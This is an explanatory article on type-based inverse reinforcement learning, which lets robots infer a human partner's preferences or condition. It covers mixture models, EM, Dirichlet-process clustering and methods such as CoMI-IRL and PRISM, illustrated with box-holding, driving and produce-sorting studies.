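# Inferring human intent in human-robot collaboration with type-based inverse reinforcement learning

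## What does it mean for a robot to infer a partner's intent and type?

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot do the same task in a shared space. The person rarely says exactly what they want from the robot, so the robot has to estimate it, usually from the person's movements. Type-based inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for doing this. Engineers record people doing the task and assume that these people fall into a small number of types. They then use the recordings to compute a rule for each type that scores situations roughly as people of that type seem to value them. When the robot works with someone new, it estimates which type they belong to and chooses its actions to suit.

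### One box, four ways to hold it

In 2015, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried this on a manufacturing task, refinishing the surface of a box (*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*). An industrial robot arm had to hold the box at a position and angle that suited the person working on it with a brush. Before the main experiment, fifteen people demonstrated the task, choosing the robot's moves as well as their own. A clustering algorithm found four groups in these demonstrations, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether people tilted and lowered it.

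Some of this variety came from the set-up of the main experiment, in which participants worked from four assigned standing positions, two for refinishing the left surface and two for the right. Each position required a different placement of the box. So a "type" here at least partly reflects where a participant was assigned to stand, and perhaps reflects lasting personal taste less than the word suggests.

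Suppose the engineers had fitted one model to everybody instead of grouping people. If half the people want the box 20 centimetres to the left and half want it 20 centimetres to the right, a model that averages their preferences puts it in the centre, where nobody wants it. If twelve of the fifteen want it on the left, a model that follows the majority suits those twelve, but the other three have to keep correcting the robot throughout their shift.

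To say this precisely, engineers describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. It has five parts, and all of them have a plain meaning for the box:

- The *states* are the situations the task can be in. Here a state is the box's horizontal position, vertical position and tilt, which Nikolaidis and colleagues divided into 726 combinations.
- The *actions* are what the robot can do at each step, in this case small shifts and turns of the box.
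- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. They depend on nothing earlier, which is the "Markov" part.
- The *reward function* scores states, or states and actions together. A person who likes the box low and tilted has a reward function with high scores for low, tilted positions.
- The *discount factor*, written γ and usually a little below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

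A *policy* specifies which action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in each state. Given an MDP, a computer can search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Getting the reward function is the hard part. An expert can write one by hand, but that takes trial and error for every type of person, and the robot will optimise the function as written, including any mistakes.

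### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Nikolaidis and colleagues used an early version, developed by Abbeel and Ng, that matches feature counts. The engineer first chooses a list of features φ(s), numbers that describe what might matter about a state *s*, such as how far left the box is or how steeply it tilts. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights *w*.

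Every policy π produces a certain amount of each feature over the course of the task. Its feature expectations are

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

where *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*. The demonstrations have feature counts too: add up the discounted features along each recorded sequence, then average over the sequences. The algorithm begins with a random policy. It looks for weights under which the demonstrators clearly outscore every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when some mixture of the collected policies has feature counts within a small distance ε of the demonstrators' counts.

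A robot that matches the demonstrators' feature counts can do about as well as they do by their own standard, because the total reward of a policy is w·μ(π). If two sets of feature counts nearly agree, the total rewards nearly agree too, whatever the true weights are, as long as they are not huge. The robot does not need to identify those weights, and it usually cannot. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour, and many less trivial rewards also fit the same data. Averaging is a problem here too. If the demonstrations come from some people who want the box on the left and others who want it on the right, the average counts fall between the two groups, and the algorithm matches them anyway.

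Feature matching needs a batch of demonstrations. A robot that watches one person make a few moves needs a probability for each move, and the moves will include slips and detours. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, with random errors:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The left side is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*. Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking *a* now and acting well afterwards. The sum runs over all the available actions *a′* and makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If the person has two moves whose Q values differ by 1, they choose the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and more than 99% when β is 5. The robot cannot separate β from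 the scale of the rewards by observing behaviour alone, because doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities.

In a variant that scores whole movements, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024) describe the model in this form in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, a survey in an Annual Reviews journal. Both versions let a robot compare candidate rewards by calculating how probable each one makes the behaviour it has just seen. Both also assume that errors are random, and Hoffman and colleagues point out that existing models leave out habits and impulses.

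### What researchers mean by "intent"

So far, "what the person wants" has meant a reward function. The wider field uses "intent" for several things, and Hoffman and colleagues distinguish three of them. A *spatial goal* is a point or object that the person is reaching for or wants the robot to reach, such as the top-left location where a tool should go. An *activity goal* is the next step in the task, such as attaching the red leg to the table. An *overall strategy* is a way of carrying out the whole task, such as having team members take equal turns.

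A robot needs quite different evidence to infer a spatial goal, an activity goal or a strategy. For a spatial goal, a fraction of a movement can be enough. One system in the survey, by Tsitos and colleagues, learned from 400 examples of people reaching for one of four objects, using only the tracked position of the wrist. Activity goals depend on what has already happened, because the order of assembly limits what can come next. Cramer and colleagues therefore treated the person's plan as a hidden path through the possible stages of an assembly. A strategy becomes apparent only over many actions. Zhao and colleagues recorded pairs of people cooking together, extracted recurring strategies from the recordings, and had the robot weight each strategy by how well it predicted the partner's behaviour.

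The box types do not fit neatly into one of these levels. They specify where the box should end up, which is spatial, but Nikolaidis and colleagues grouped people by their whole sequences of moves, which is closer to a strategy.

Hoffman and colleagues treat fatigue, skill and trust as features of the person that matter for collaboration, separate from goals and intentions. A worker doesn't intend to be tired, but fatigue changes what the worker does next, so a robot that ignores it will predict badly. The methods for estimating these features also differ. Messeri and colleagues estimated physical fatigue by training a neural network to predict muscle activation from movement, then used the estimate to shift tasks between person and robot. Liu and colleagues modeled skill by fitting each person a learning curve that flattens with repetition. Trust models mostly track the robot's errors and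 how often the person steps in.

Separating goals from features is useful in practice because the same movement can be evidence of either. A person whose hand slows down near the box might want the box lower, or might have a sore arm.

Hoffman and colleagues judge that existing work usually covers limited domains, makes unrealistic simplifications about intentions and mostly predicts only the short term. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling people, who have inner lives that no current model captures and who adapt to the robot, so that "any inference" tends to "expire quickly". Intention is also poorly defined. Models from the 1990s built around beliefs, desires and intentions tried to represent false beliefs, long-range plans and conditional intentions (sand the left side first, unless the varnish is still wet), whereas most current systems reduce intent to a choice among a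 few goals, positions or strategies. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so researchers usually measure whether the task went well and take that as a sign that the inference was right, although a task can go well even when the inference was wrong.

That verdict comes from a survey with a limited scope. It appeared online in November 2023 and mostly covers the three years before. It leaves out autonomous driving and the branch of machine learning that studies preference learning and learning from demonstrations, which is closely related to IRL. Still, the description fits type-based methods well, because four ways to hold one box is a limited domain and a short list of types is a deliberate simplification.

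### Types, from game theory to robots

The word "type" comes from economics. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, wanted to analyse games whose players do not know one another's payoffs. In one example, two firms compete on price, each unsure of the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and so on without end.

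Harsanyi imagined that chance draws each player from a population of mixed types. A type is a list of attributes that Harsanyi describes as physical, social and psychological, covering what the player values, what resources they have and what they know about the others. Each player knows only their own type, but they all know the probabilities with which chance draws the types. This shared probability distribution replaces an endless series of guesses about each other's guesses.

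Researchers in artificial intelligence kept Harsanyi's hidden types and probabilities but changed what a type contains. In Harsanyi's theory, behaviour has to be worked out from each type's payoffs and knowledge, whereas *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of how software agents model each other, defines a type as a complete specification of behaviour. Given the history of the interaction, a type assigns a probability to each action the other agent could take next. A domain expert can write the types by hand, or a program can learn them from earlier interactions or generate them from the task. The agent starts with a prior belief, which is a probability for each type before it has seen anything, and revises this belief after every action.

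*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) combines the two traditions and describes collaboration as a two-player game with incomplete information. The robot looks for the policy that earns the most reward over the task, but the result also depends on the person's actions, and the robot may know neither the person's reward function nor their policy. In the simplest arrangement, the person leads and the robot assists, so the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own. If the person's reward function and policy both depend on a type *y*, and the robot has already learned them for each value of *y*, it only needs to infer a new worker's *y*.

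### Preference types and condition types

In the box task, *y* stands for what the person wants, so it is a preference type. A second line of work uses "type" for the state a person is in, such as fatigued or rested, which is a condition type.

*Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sengadu Suresh, 2024) describes people sorting produce on a conveyor. A good sorter discards visibly blemished items at once and inspects the rest closely before deciding. After a long stretch the sorter tires, sorts less well, and may stop altogether until some energy returns. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee, 2025) builds this change into a model of teams whose members can switch type, and names both fatigue and trust as hidden factors.

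How the robot should respond depends on which meaning of "type" applies. It should go along with a preference type, for example by holding the box low for a person who likes it low. With a condition type, it should often compensate instead. In Sengadu Suresh's work, the robot speeds up while its partner is tired, to keep up the team's output. It should slow down again once the partner recovers, because the faster mode uses more energy and puts an active person at risk. Misreading a preference puts the box in an awkward place, which is less dangerous than mistaking a rested worker for a tired one, when the robot may move a fast arm near somebody who is still reaching across the belt.

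They also differ in how much they change over time. For the box task, Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that a person's type stays constant throughout a demonstration. That assumption is reasonable for a preference but wrong for tiredness, which changes over a shift.

Some types in the literature fit neither label. In some of the work that Nikolaidis and colleagues summarise in their 2017 overview, the type is a person's willingness to drop their own plan and follow the robot's. Such willingness is neither a goal nor quite a bodily or mental condition.

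### What a short list of types buys, and what it costs

The alternative to types is to learn a new model for each person. Nikolaidis and Shah had earlier tried this with cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles in a virtual environment so the robot can learn that person's preferences. Cross-training improved teamwork, but more complex tasks take many rounds, which people find tedious. The case for types rests on pilot studies by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which people followed a limited number of "dominant" strategies even when a very large number of action sequences would complete the task. This pattern may not hold for tasks beyond those they studied.

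A robot that only has to work out which of a few known types its partner is can do so from very few actions. Suppose there are four types, all equally likely at the start, and each action the person takes is three times as probable under their true type as under any of the others. The robot's belief in the true type reaches 90% after three actions and nearly 99% after five. Five actions would be too few to learn a whole reward function. Albrecht and Stone note that this speed depends on the set containing the true type or one sufficiently similar to it.

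If a person's type is not in the robot's set, the robot can still become confident in a wrong type, because the probabilities always add up to one and any belief that one wrong type loses goes to another. How much this matters depends on how similar the closest type is. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments by Barrett and colleagues in a simulated pursuit game, where an agent could perform well without its partners' true types in its set, provided that the set included similar ones. A small set of demonstrations is likely to leave gaps. If one worker in twenty holds some preference, there is a 46% chance that none of fifteen randomly chosen demonstrators will show it.

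Nikolaidis and colleagues suggested a possible compromise for future work, in which the robot starts with the policy for the new person's type and then refines it for that individual as they work together.

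## How are several reward functions learned from the demonstrations of different people?

Before a robot can recognise a type, engineers need a reward function for each type, and they usually have to learn these from unlabelled recordings. Nobody has marked which person belongs to which type, and nobody knows how many types there are. Most methods treat the recordings as a mixture: they assume that K reward functions produced the data and that each demonstration came from exactly one of them. The probability of a recorded trajectory τ, meaning one sequence of states and actions, is then

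$$P(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \, P(\tau \mid R_k)$$

Here ρₖ is the share of demonstrations that come from type *k*, and the shares add up to one. P(τ | Rₖ) is the probability that a person with reward function Rₖ would produce this trajectory. Under Boltzmann rationality, it is the product of the probabilities of all the person's actions. (The transition probabilities belong in the product too, but they are the same for every type and cancel out when an algorithm compares types.)

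### One reward for two kinds of driver

A single reward function fitted to demonstrations of different driving styles can fail to reproduce any of them. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018) simulated a five-lane road with an aggressive driver that overtakes other cars and cuts in front of them, and an evasive driver that stays as far from them as possible. They fitted a single reward function to 25 trajectories from each driver, using maximum-entropy IRL, the variant that scores whole trajectories. The resulting driver was neither aggressive nor evasive. The likelihood of the demonstrations was about 10⁻¹¹ under the single reward and 1.5 × 10⁻³ under a mixture model that separated the two styles.

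Maximum-entropy IRL matches the average feature counts in the data. If one driver crowds other cars and another avoids them, a learned reward function that produces a moderate distance can match their average, even though neither driver keeps that distance. Recording more trajectories in the same proportions would not fix this, because the average would stay the same.

In the box task, if horizontal position is the only feature and the left and right groups balance, this averaging produces a fitted weight of zero on position. The robot then treats everyone as indifferent to where the box goes.

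### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

Engineers could run ordinary IRL once per type if the recordings were labelled by type, and they could work out the labels if they had the reward functions. When they have neither, they can use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for data with missing labels, in which they guess one, use it to improve the other, and repeat. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) applied EM to IRL, and much of the later work builds on that version or competes with it.

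The algorithm starts with K random reward functions and random shares. In the expectation step, it computes how likely each trajectory is to belong to each type:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \, P(\tau_i \mid R_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j \, P(\tau_i \mid R_j)}$$

Suppose two types have equal shares, and a trajectory has a likelihood of 0.06 under the first type's reward and 0.02 under the second's. Multiplying each share by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the trajectory belongs 75% to the first type and 25% to the second. If the algorithm currently estimates that only one demonstration in five comes from the first type, the same likelihoods give 43% and 57%.

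In the maximisation step, the algorithm updates the shares and the rewards. The new share of type *k* is the average of zᵢₖ over all trajectories. The new reward for type *k* is the one that makes the data most probable when each trajectory counts in proportion to its membership:

$$R_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{R} \sum_{i} z_{ik} \log P(\tau_i \mid R)$$

The trajectory in the example therefore counts as three quarters of a demonstration when the algorithm refits the first reward, and as one quarter when it refits the second. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Rajasekaran and colleagues write out the direction in which the weights move. In the notation used for feature matching, it is

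$$\sum_i z_{ik}\,\big(\phi(\tau_i) - \mu(\pi_k)\big)$$

where φ(τᵢ) is the feature count of trajectory *i* and μ(πₖ) is what the current policy for type *k* produces. The update stops when the policy's features equal the weighted average of the demonstrators' features.

Suppose three people hold the box 20 cm left, 18 cm left and 20 cm right, and their current memberships in the first of two types are 90%, 75% and 10%. The target for the first reward is then about 17 cm left, and the target for the second is about 9 cm right. A plain average would give both types a target of 6 cm left. The second target is still about 11 cm from where the third person wants the box, but it is on the correct side. On the next round, the third person fits the second type better, the other two fit it worse, and the targets move further apart.

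Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on a small grid with puddles, using one simulated expert that walked around the puddles to the goal and another that ignored them. Given twelve unlabelled trajectories, the algorithm assigned the clear ones to the correct expert and split the ambiguous ones between clusters. This split is desirable because an expert who ignores puddles will sometimes take a dry path by chance, so a dry path reveals little about which expert took it.

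They then had one person drive a simulated car in four styles, which differed in whether the driver hit other cars and whether the driver left the road. The learner had to adapt to a new trajectory in one of these styles. Clustering the old data first worked much better than learning from the new trajectory alone, and better than learning one reward from all the data. They also tried seven IRL methods in the maximisation step. The two that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations did best, which makes sense because EM also maximises likelihood.

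EM's main weakness is that it can settle on a poor answer. A complete maximisation step never lowers the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm may stop at a point where only a large change would improve the result. Long demonstrations probably make this worse, because memberships become nearly all-or-nothing while the rewards are still rough guesses. If each action is 1.5 times as probable under one reward as under another, a sequence of twenty actions is more than 3,000 times as probable. On the driving data, Rajasekaran and colleagues found that a version of EM with the correct number of types often put all the drivers in one cluster and learned the same useless average as before. To give EM a better starting point, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, proposed first grouping the demonstrations by their features and then running EM from those groups.

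### How many types?

EM needs the number of reward functions, K, in advance. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) fixed K at two or five while the true number ran from one to six, and the learned behaviour got worse whether K was too low or too high. If K is too low, different people share a reward, and if it is too high, each reward is learned from fewer demonstrations. A high guess seems to have done little harm in the puddle experiment, where Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set K to five for only two experts and got two distinct policies and three copies, which an engineer can merge.

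K is sometimes limited for practical reasons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for powered leg exoskeletons for medical use. A manufacturer can validate five policies but hardly five thousand, so their method lets the manufacturer choose K. The method also uses EM, but it learns from users' labels of short movements as good or bad, not from demonstrations. Each user counts fully towards one cluster and slightly towards all the others, which keeps a cluster with two or three members from overfitting their labels. In simulated walking and running tasks with sparse, noisy labels, the resulting policies beat both a single shared policy and a separate policy for each user. The gain over separate policies suggests that a few types can serve individuals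 better than full personalisation when each individual supplies little data.

Engineers can also cluster the demonstrations several times with different values of K and compare the results with a dispersion criterion. A common one divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them, with a correction for the number of clusters:

$$\frac{B/(K-1)}{W/(n-K)}$$

B is the squared distance of the cluster centres from the overall mean, counted once per member, W is the squared distance of the members from their own centres, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. Suppose six people hold the box 19, 20 and 21 cm to the left and 19, 20 and 21 cm to the right. Two clusters score 2,400. Splitting one side further reduces W a little, but the score falls to about 1,440, so the criterion selects two. The formula has no value for K = 1, so it cannot show that everybody is of the same type. The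 result also depends on what the engineer measures. If the recordings leave out tilt, people who differ only in tilt look identical.

### Letting the number of types grow

A year after the EM paper, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed the need to fix K. They used a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over ways of dividing data into groups that puts no upper limit on the number of groups. Statisticians explain it with a Chinese restaurant. Each new customer joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant α, the concentration parameter. For trajectory *m* out of M, the rule is

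$$P(\text{type } k) = \frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new type}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

where Mₖ is the number of other trajectories already in type *k*.

If fourteen of fifteen demonstrators are already in groups of seven, four, two and one, and α = 1, the last person has a prior probability of 7/15 of joining the largest group and 1/15 of starting a new one. The algorithm combines these prior probabilities with how well each reward explains the person's behaviour. If a new reward makes the trajectory twenty times as probable as any existing one does, the chance of a new group rises from 7% to 59%.

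Choi and Kim's algorithm repeats two kinds of update. The first proposes moving a trajectory to another group, drawing a reward from the prior if that group is new, and accepts the move with a probability that depends on whether the other group's reward fits the trajectory better. The second shifts each group's reward to better fit the group's trajectories, with some random noise added. The noise and the occasional new group help the algorithm escape the local optima where EM gets stuck.

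The difference was large in a simulated highway task with three driving styles and three trajectories per style. Choi and Kim measured how much value a driver would lose by following the learned reward instead of the true one. The loss was 0.35 for their method, 0.52 for fitting every trajectory separately, 4.53 for EM with three types (the correct number), and 0.89 for EM with six. Advice to guess the right number of types is therefore less useful than it sounds, because EM with the correct number did far worse than fitting every trajectory separately, and adding extra types removed most of the loss.

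They also recorded four players, who may have been people or programs, playing a Mario game in different styles, three times each. Their method grouped the recordings into five clusters. It put one recording of the player who mainly collected coins with those of the expert player, who both collected coins and killed enemies. It split the three recordings of the player who preferred killing enemies between two clusters. If the players had been workers, the robot would have had two reward functions for one of them and would have mistaken another for a different worker in one of three demonstrations.

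Bighashdel and colleagues combined the restaurant rule with neural networks. All types share one network that turns raw features into more useful ones, and each type adds a small part of its own. This matters when the reward is not a weighted sum of the features the engineer thought of, for example when a worker dislikes having the box both low and tilted but doesn't mind either alone. On grid worlds with such rewards, their method clearly outperformed both EM and Choi and Kim's algorithm.

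The number of types the algorithm finds depends partly on the prior, which is set by α. Before any behaviour is observed, the expected number of types among fifteen demonstrators is about 3.3 with α = 1 and 5.8 with α = 3, and it rises slowly as more people are added. Bighashdel and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.5 and 1, whereas Rajasekaran and colleagues used 3 and saw little change with values up to 10. The prior matters less when there is enough data, but fifteen demonstrations is a small dataset.

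Rajasekaran and colleagues also ran their version of the restaurant method on cars in a more realistic simulator, again with 25 aggressive and 25 evasive trajectories. They expected two clusters and got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. The two large clusters matched the two styles. The researchers attribute the small ones to inconsistencies in how the simulator's controller generated the driving, and count it as an advantage that the algorithm set these trajectories aside. On a factory floor, it would be risky to explain small clusters this way, because a cluster with one member could come from a botched recording or from the only left-handed person in the sample, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two.

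### Clustering the behaviour before learning any reward

EM and the restaurant methods group two trajectories together if the same reward would explain both. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) introduces CoMI-IRL, which instead groups trajectories with similar movements first and then learns a reward for each group.

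The method first uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to convert each trajectory into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, the same trajectory goes through the network twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. Training brings these two embeddings closer together and moves them away from the embeddings of other trajectories. It also keeps the embeddings of short segments close to that of the trajectory they come from. Next, the method links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and finds densely connected groups, using settings under which the groups remain stable. The number of groups determines the number of types. Finally, an ordinary single-reward method learns a reward function from each group separately.

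Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated bodies: two robot arms, a walking biped, a one-legged hopper and a two-dimensional "cheetah". They trained three or six expert policies for each body and recorded 100 demonstrations from each policy. The main baseline was Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 reward-first method that needs K in advance and labels for 1% of the data. The other was plain k-means clustering, with no embedding. They gave both baselines the correct K. The table shows how closely the clusters found match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

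| Simulated body | True types | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Pusher (arm) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

With the wrong K, Ess-InfoGAIL did even worse. On Hopper, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.58 with six types and 0.42 with twelve. CoMI-IRL also learned rewards closer to the true ones on four of the five bodies. On Pusher, the distance from the true rewards was 0.34 for CoMI-IRL and 0.64 for the best version of Ess-InfoGAIL, where 0 is a perfect match. But once k-means had the correct K, it found the groups on Pusher and Hopper as well as CoMI-IRL did, and CoMI-IRL's embedding is useful when the movements overlap.

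Reacher is the exception and the most informative case for human-robot collaboration. CoMI-IRL found twelve types there instead of six, because the arm can reach each of the six targets with the elbow up or down. The true reward depends only on where the fingertip goes, so the method had split every preference in two. Its individual rewards were further from the true rewards (a distance of 0.71) than those of Ess-InfoGAIL with six types (0.62). When Mone and colleagues combined the rewards in each pair, the distance dropped to 0.54, but this requires someone to identify which clusters belong together.

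Whether a left-handed and a right-handed worker with the same preference should be separate types depends on what the robot uses the types for. They should be one type if the robot only needs to know where the person wants the box, but two if it has to keep its own arm clear of the person's elbow.

The opposite error, grouping people who move in the same way for different reasons, is harder to spot. One worker may keep the box low because of a short reach, and another because a lamp glares off the varnish when the box is higher. Behaviour-first clustering puts them in one group and learns one reward. On a bench without the lamp, the second worker would want the box raised, but the robot would keep it low. Reward-first methods do no better if both rewards make the recorded movements equally probable, an example of the general ambiguity of rewards. Separating the two workers would require recordings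 from a second bench without the lamp.

Reward-first methods should do better when people move in nearly the same way but make a few different decisions. For example, two people may sort produce with the same arm motions, but one discards lightly bruised items and the other keeps them. This difference may barely change a measure of overall similarity, but each choice that is improbable under a reward function sharply lowers the demonstration's likelihood under that function. The simulated experts in Mone and colleagues' tests had different targets or directions of travel, so their different aims always showed in their movements.

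Separating the two stages makes it easier to add people later. Mone and colleagues withheld some expert policies, then added them and updated the encoder without retraining everything. The method found the right groups for the two arms, counting the elbow variants, but split the new behaviour into too many groups for the other three bodies.

### An intention for every step

The mixtures described so far assign a whole trajectory to one reward, which is a strange assumption for a task with several stages. As early as 2012, *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead split the observations into groups, each with its own simple reward. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) takes this further with PRISM, which estimates an intention at every step.

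PRISM adds a small recurrent network, a neural network that carries a running summary of everything it has seen so far. At step *i*, the network gives each intention *k* a weight fᵢₖ, which plays the part of the fixed share ρₖ in ordinary EM. The probability that the person has intention *k* at that step is

$$w_{ik} = \frac{f_{ik}\,\pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_{j} f_{ij}\,\pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where πₖ is the policy for intention *k*. Suppose the network gives "carry" a weight of 0.8 and "grasp" 0.2, and the observed action has a probability of 0.1 under carrying and 0.6 under grasping. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, so the method now believes 60% in grasping. As in EM, these probabilities then weight each step when the algorithm refits the rewards. Because the weights depend on the whole history, PRISM can represent a switch that builds up gradually, such as giving up after repeated failures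 or slowing down with fatigue. Earlier methods let the next intention depend only on the current one, or on a short, fixed window of the past.

Sheng and colleagues first built a grid world in which a simulated agent heads for a goal but becomes more likely to abandon it each time it hits a barrier. PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, but its advantage in recovering the rewards was less complete than the researchers suggest in their text. Its error was lower than that of a single-reward method for the "abandon" intention (5.60 against 6.74) but higher for the "goal" intention (2.40 against 2.06).

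The next data came from ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes. With three intentions, PRISM recovered water-seeking, going home and exploring. Its average log-likelihood on unseen data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. This modest gain is equivalent to giving each move the mice made a probability of about 52% instead of 48%.

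Finally, Sheng and colleagues ran PRISM on BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. With four intentions, it divided the recordings into approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling, without using labels. The log-likelihood rose from −2.52 with one intention to −1.17 with four and −0.82 with six, and showed no sign of levelling off. They settled on four because with five or more the segments became too short to name. They thus chose K for readability, while Kim and colleagues chose it with validation costs in mind. On this dataset, they compared only versions of PRISM, so the results don't show whether another method would have done as well.

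PRISM's intentions are closer to what Hoffman and colleagues call activity goals than to the types in the box task. Everyone who moves an object approaches, grasps and carries it, so two workers with opposite preferences may go through the same phases. PRISM also needs the complete recording before it starts, so a robot that must respond during the task can't use it. TB-DecAIRL, an algorithm from 2025, deals more directly with team members whose type changes as they work.

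### A recipe for each person

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between grouping people into types, which treats everyone in a group as identical, and learning each person's reward from scratch. Each agent has its own reward, which is a weighted blend of a few components that all agents share. The method learns the components from everyone's data together and learns only the weights separately for each agent. For example, a worker's reward could be 70% "low box" and 30% "steep tilt" even if no other worker has that mix.

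Pooling demonstrations also lets the method estimate how a person would value situations missing from their own demonstrations, if others with overlapping preferences have been in those situations. The most demanding part of the computation grows with the number of components, not the number of people. With 128 agents, the method ran up to 13 times faster than one that handled each agent separately.

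This approach is close to the compromise that Nikolaidis and colleagues suggested in 2015, in which the robot starts from a type and then refines it for the individual. It is less interpretable, since a manufacturer can inspect and certify four policies more easily than a continuous range of them. It also still assumes that a few shared components are enough, so a person who wants something that no other demonstrator wanted remains a problem.

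### Whose demonstrations?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated agents whose rewards or rules the researchers wrote themselves. This is true of the studies by Rajasekaran and colleagues, Bighashdel and colleagues, and Mone and colleagues, and of most of Choi and Kim's tests. Simulation is useful because the true number of types is known, so researchers can score a method's answer. It also makes the problem easier, because simulated experts seldom hesitate, experiment or fall between two types. Mone and colleagues call for a user study with real-world data, where they expect the differences between behaviours to be subtler.

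The data from living demonstrators come from settings other than working beside a robot. PRISM's labyrinth results are about mice. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, used EM to group students by the hidden rewards behind their choices in a tutoring program, and predicted those choices better than methods that assume one reward for everybody. That is good evidence that real people differ in ways a mixture can capture, even with only 53 demonstrations. But choosing how to work through a probability problem on a screen is very different from handling a box next to a moving robot arm. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' driving data came from one person acting out four styles, which probably differ more clearly than the styles of four people would. The people in BridgeData V2 controlled a robot but did not work beside one.

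Unlike these studies, the box study learned several reward functions from people sharing a physical task with a robot. It had fifteen demonstrators and found four types using another method that starts with behaviour, clustering the patterns of transitions in each person's demonstration before learning any rewards.

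## How does a robot recognise a new partner's type and act on it?

In the box study, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a system that covered every step from recordings to robot movements. A program sorted the demonstrations into groups and learned a reward function for each group. A planner then combined these rewards into one policy for a robot whose partner's group is not yet known. During the task, the robot tracked the person's hand, updated its belief about the person's type and looked up its next move. The engineers set the type-recognition part by hand instead of learning it from data.

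Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues had described a first version of the system a year earlier, in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014). They tested it on the box task and on a simpler one, in which a person places three screws and a robot drills each one. Some people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was in place, while others wanted it to wait until they had placed all three. An expert labelled the first group "efficient" and the second "safe".

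### Grouping people by what follows what

The clustering algorithm represents each group by a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each action given the action before it. The table covers the person's actions and the robot's together, so it captures how people respond to the robot and what they want it to do next. If *x*ʲ is the *j*-th action in a sequence of length *l*, the probability of the sequence under group *z* is

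$$\prod_{j=2}^{l} \theta_z(x^j \mid x^{j-1})$$

where θ_z is the group's matrix. The algorithm starts with random matrices. It assigns each sequence to the group whose matrix makes it most probable, recomputes each matrix by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it, and repeats until no sequence changes group. This is a "hard" form of expectation-maximisation, in which each demonstration belongs entirely to one group.

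In the screw task, this works because the two groups order their actions differently. Ignoring which screw is which, an efficient sequence runs place, drill, place, drill, place, drill, while a safe one runs place, place, place, drill, drill, drill. Drilling follows every placement in the efficient group but only one in three in the safe group, so two placements in a row are enough to tell the groups apart. Using three demonstrations from each of 18 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues left out one person at a time, clustered the rest and classified the person left out. The results agreed with the expert's labels 96.5% of the time.

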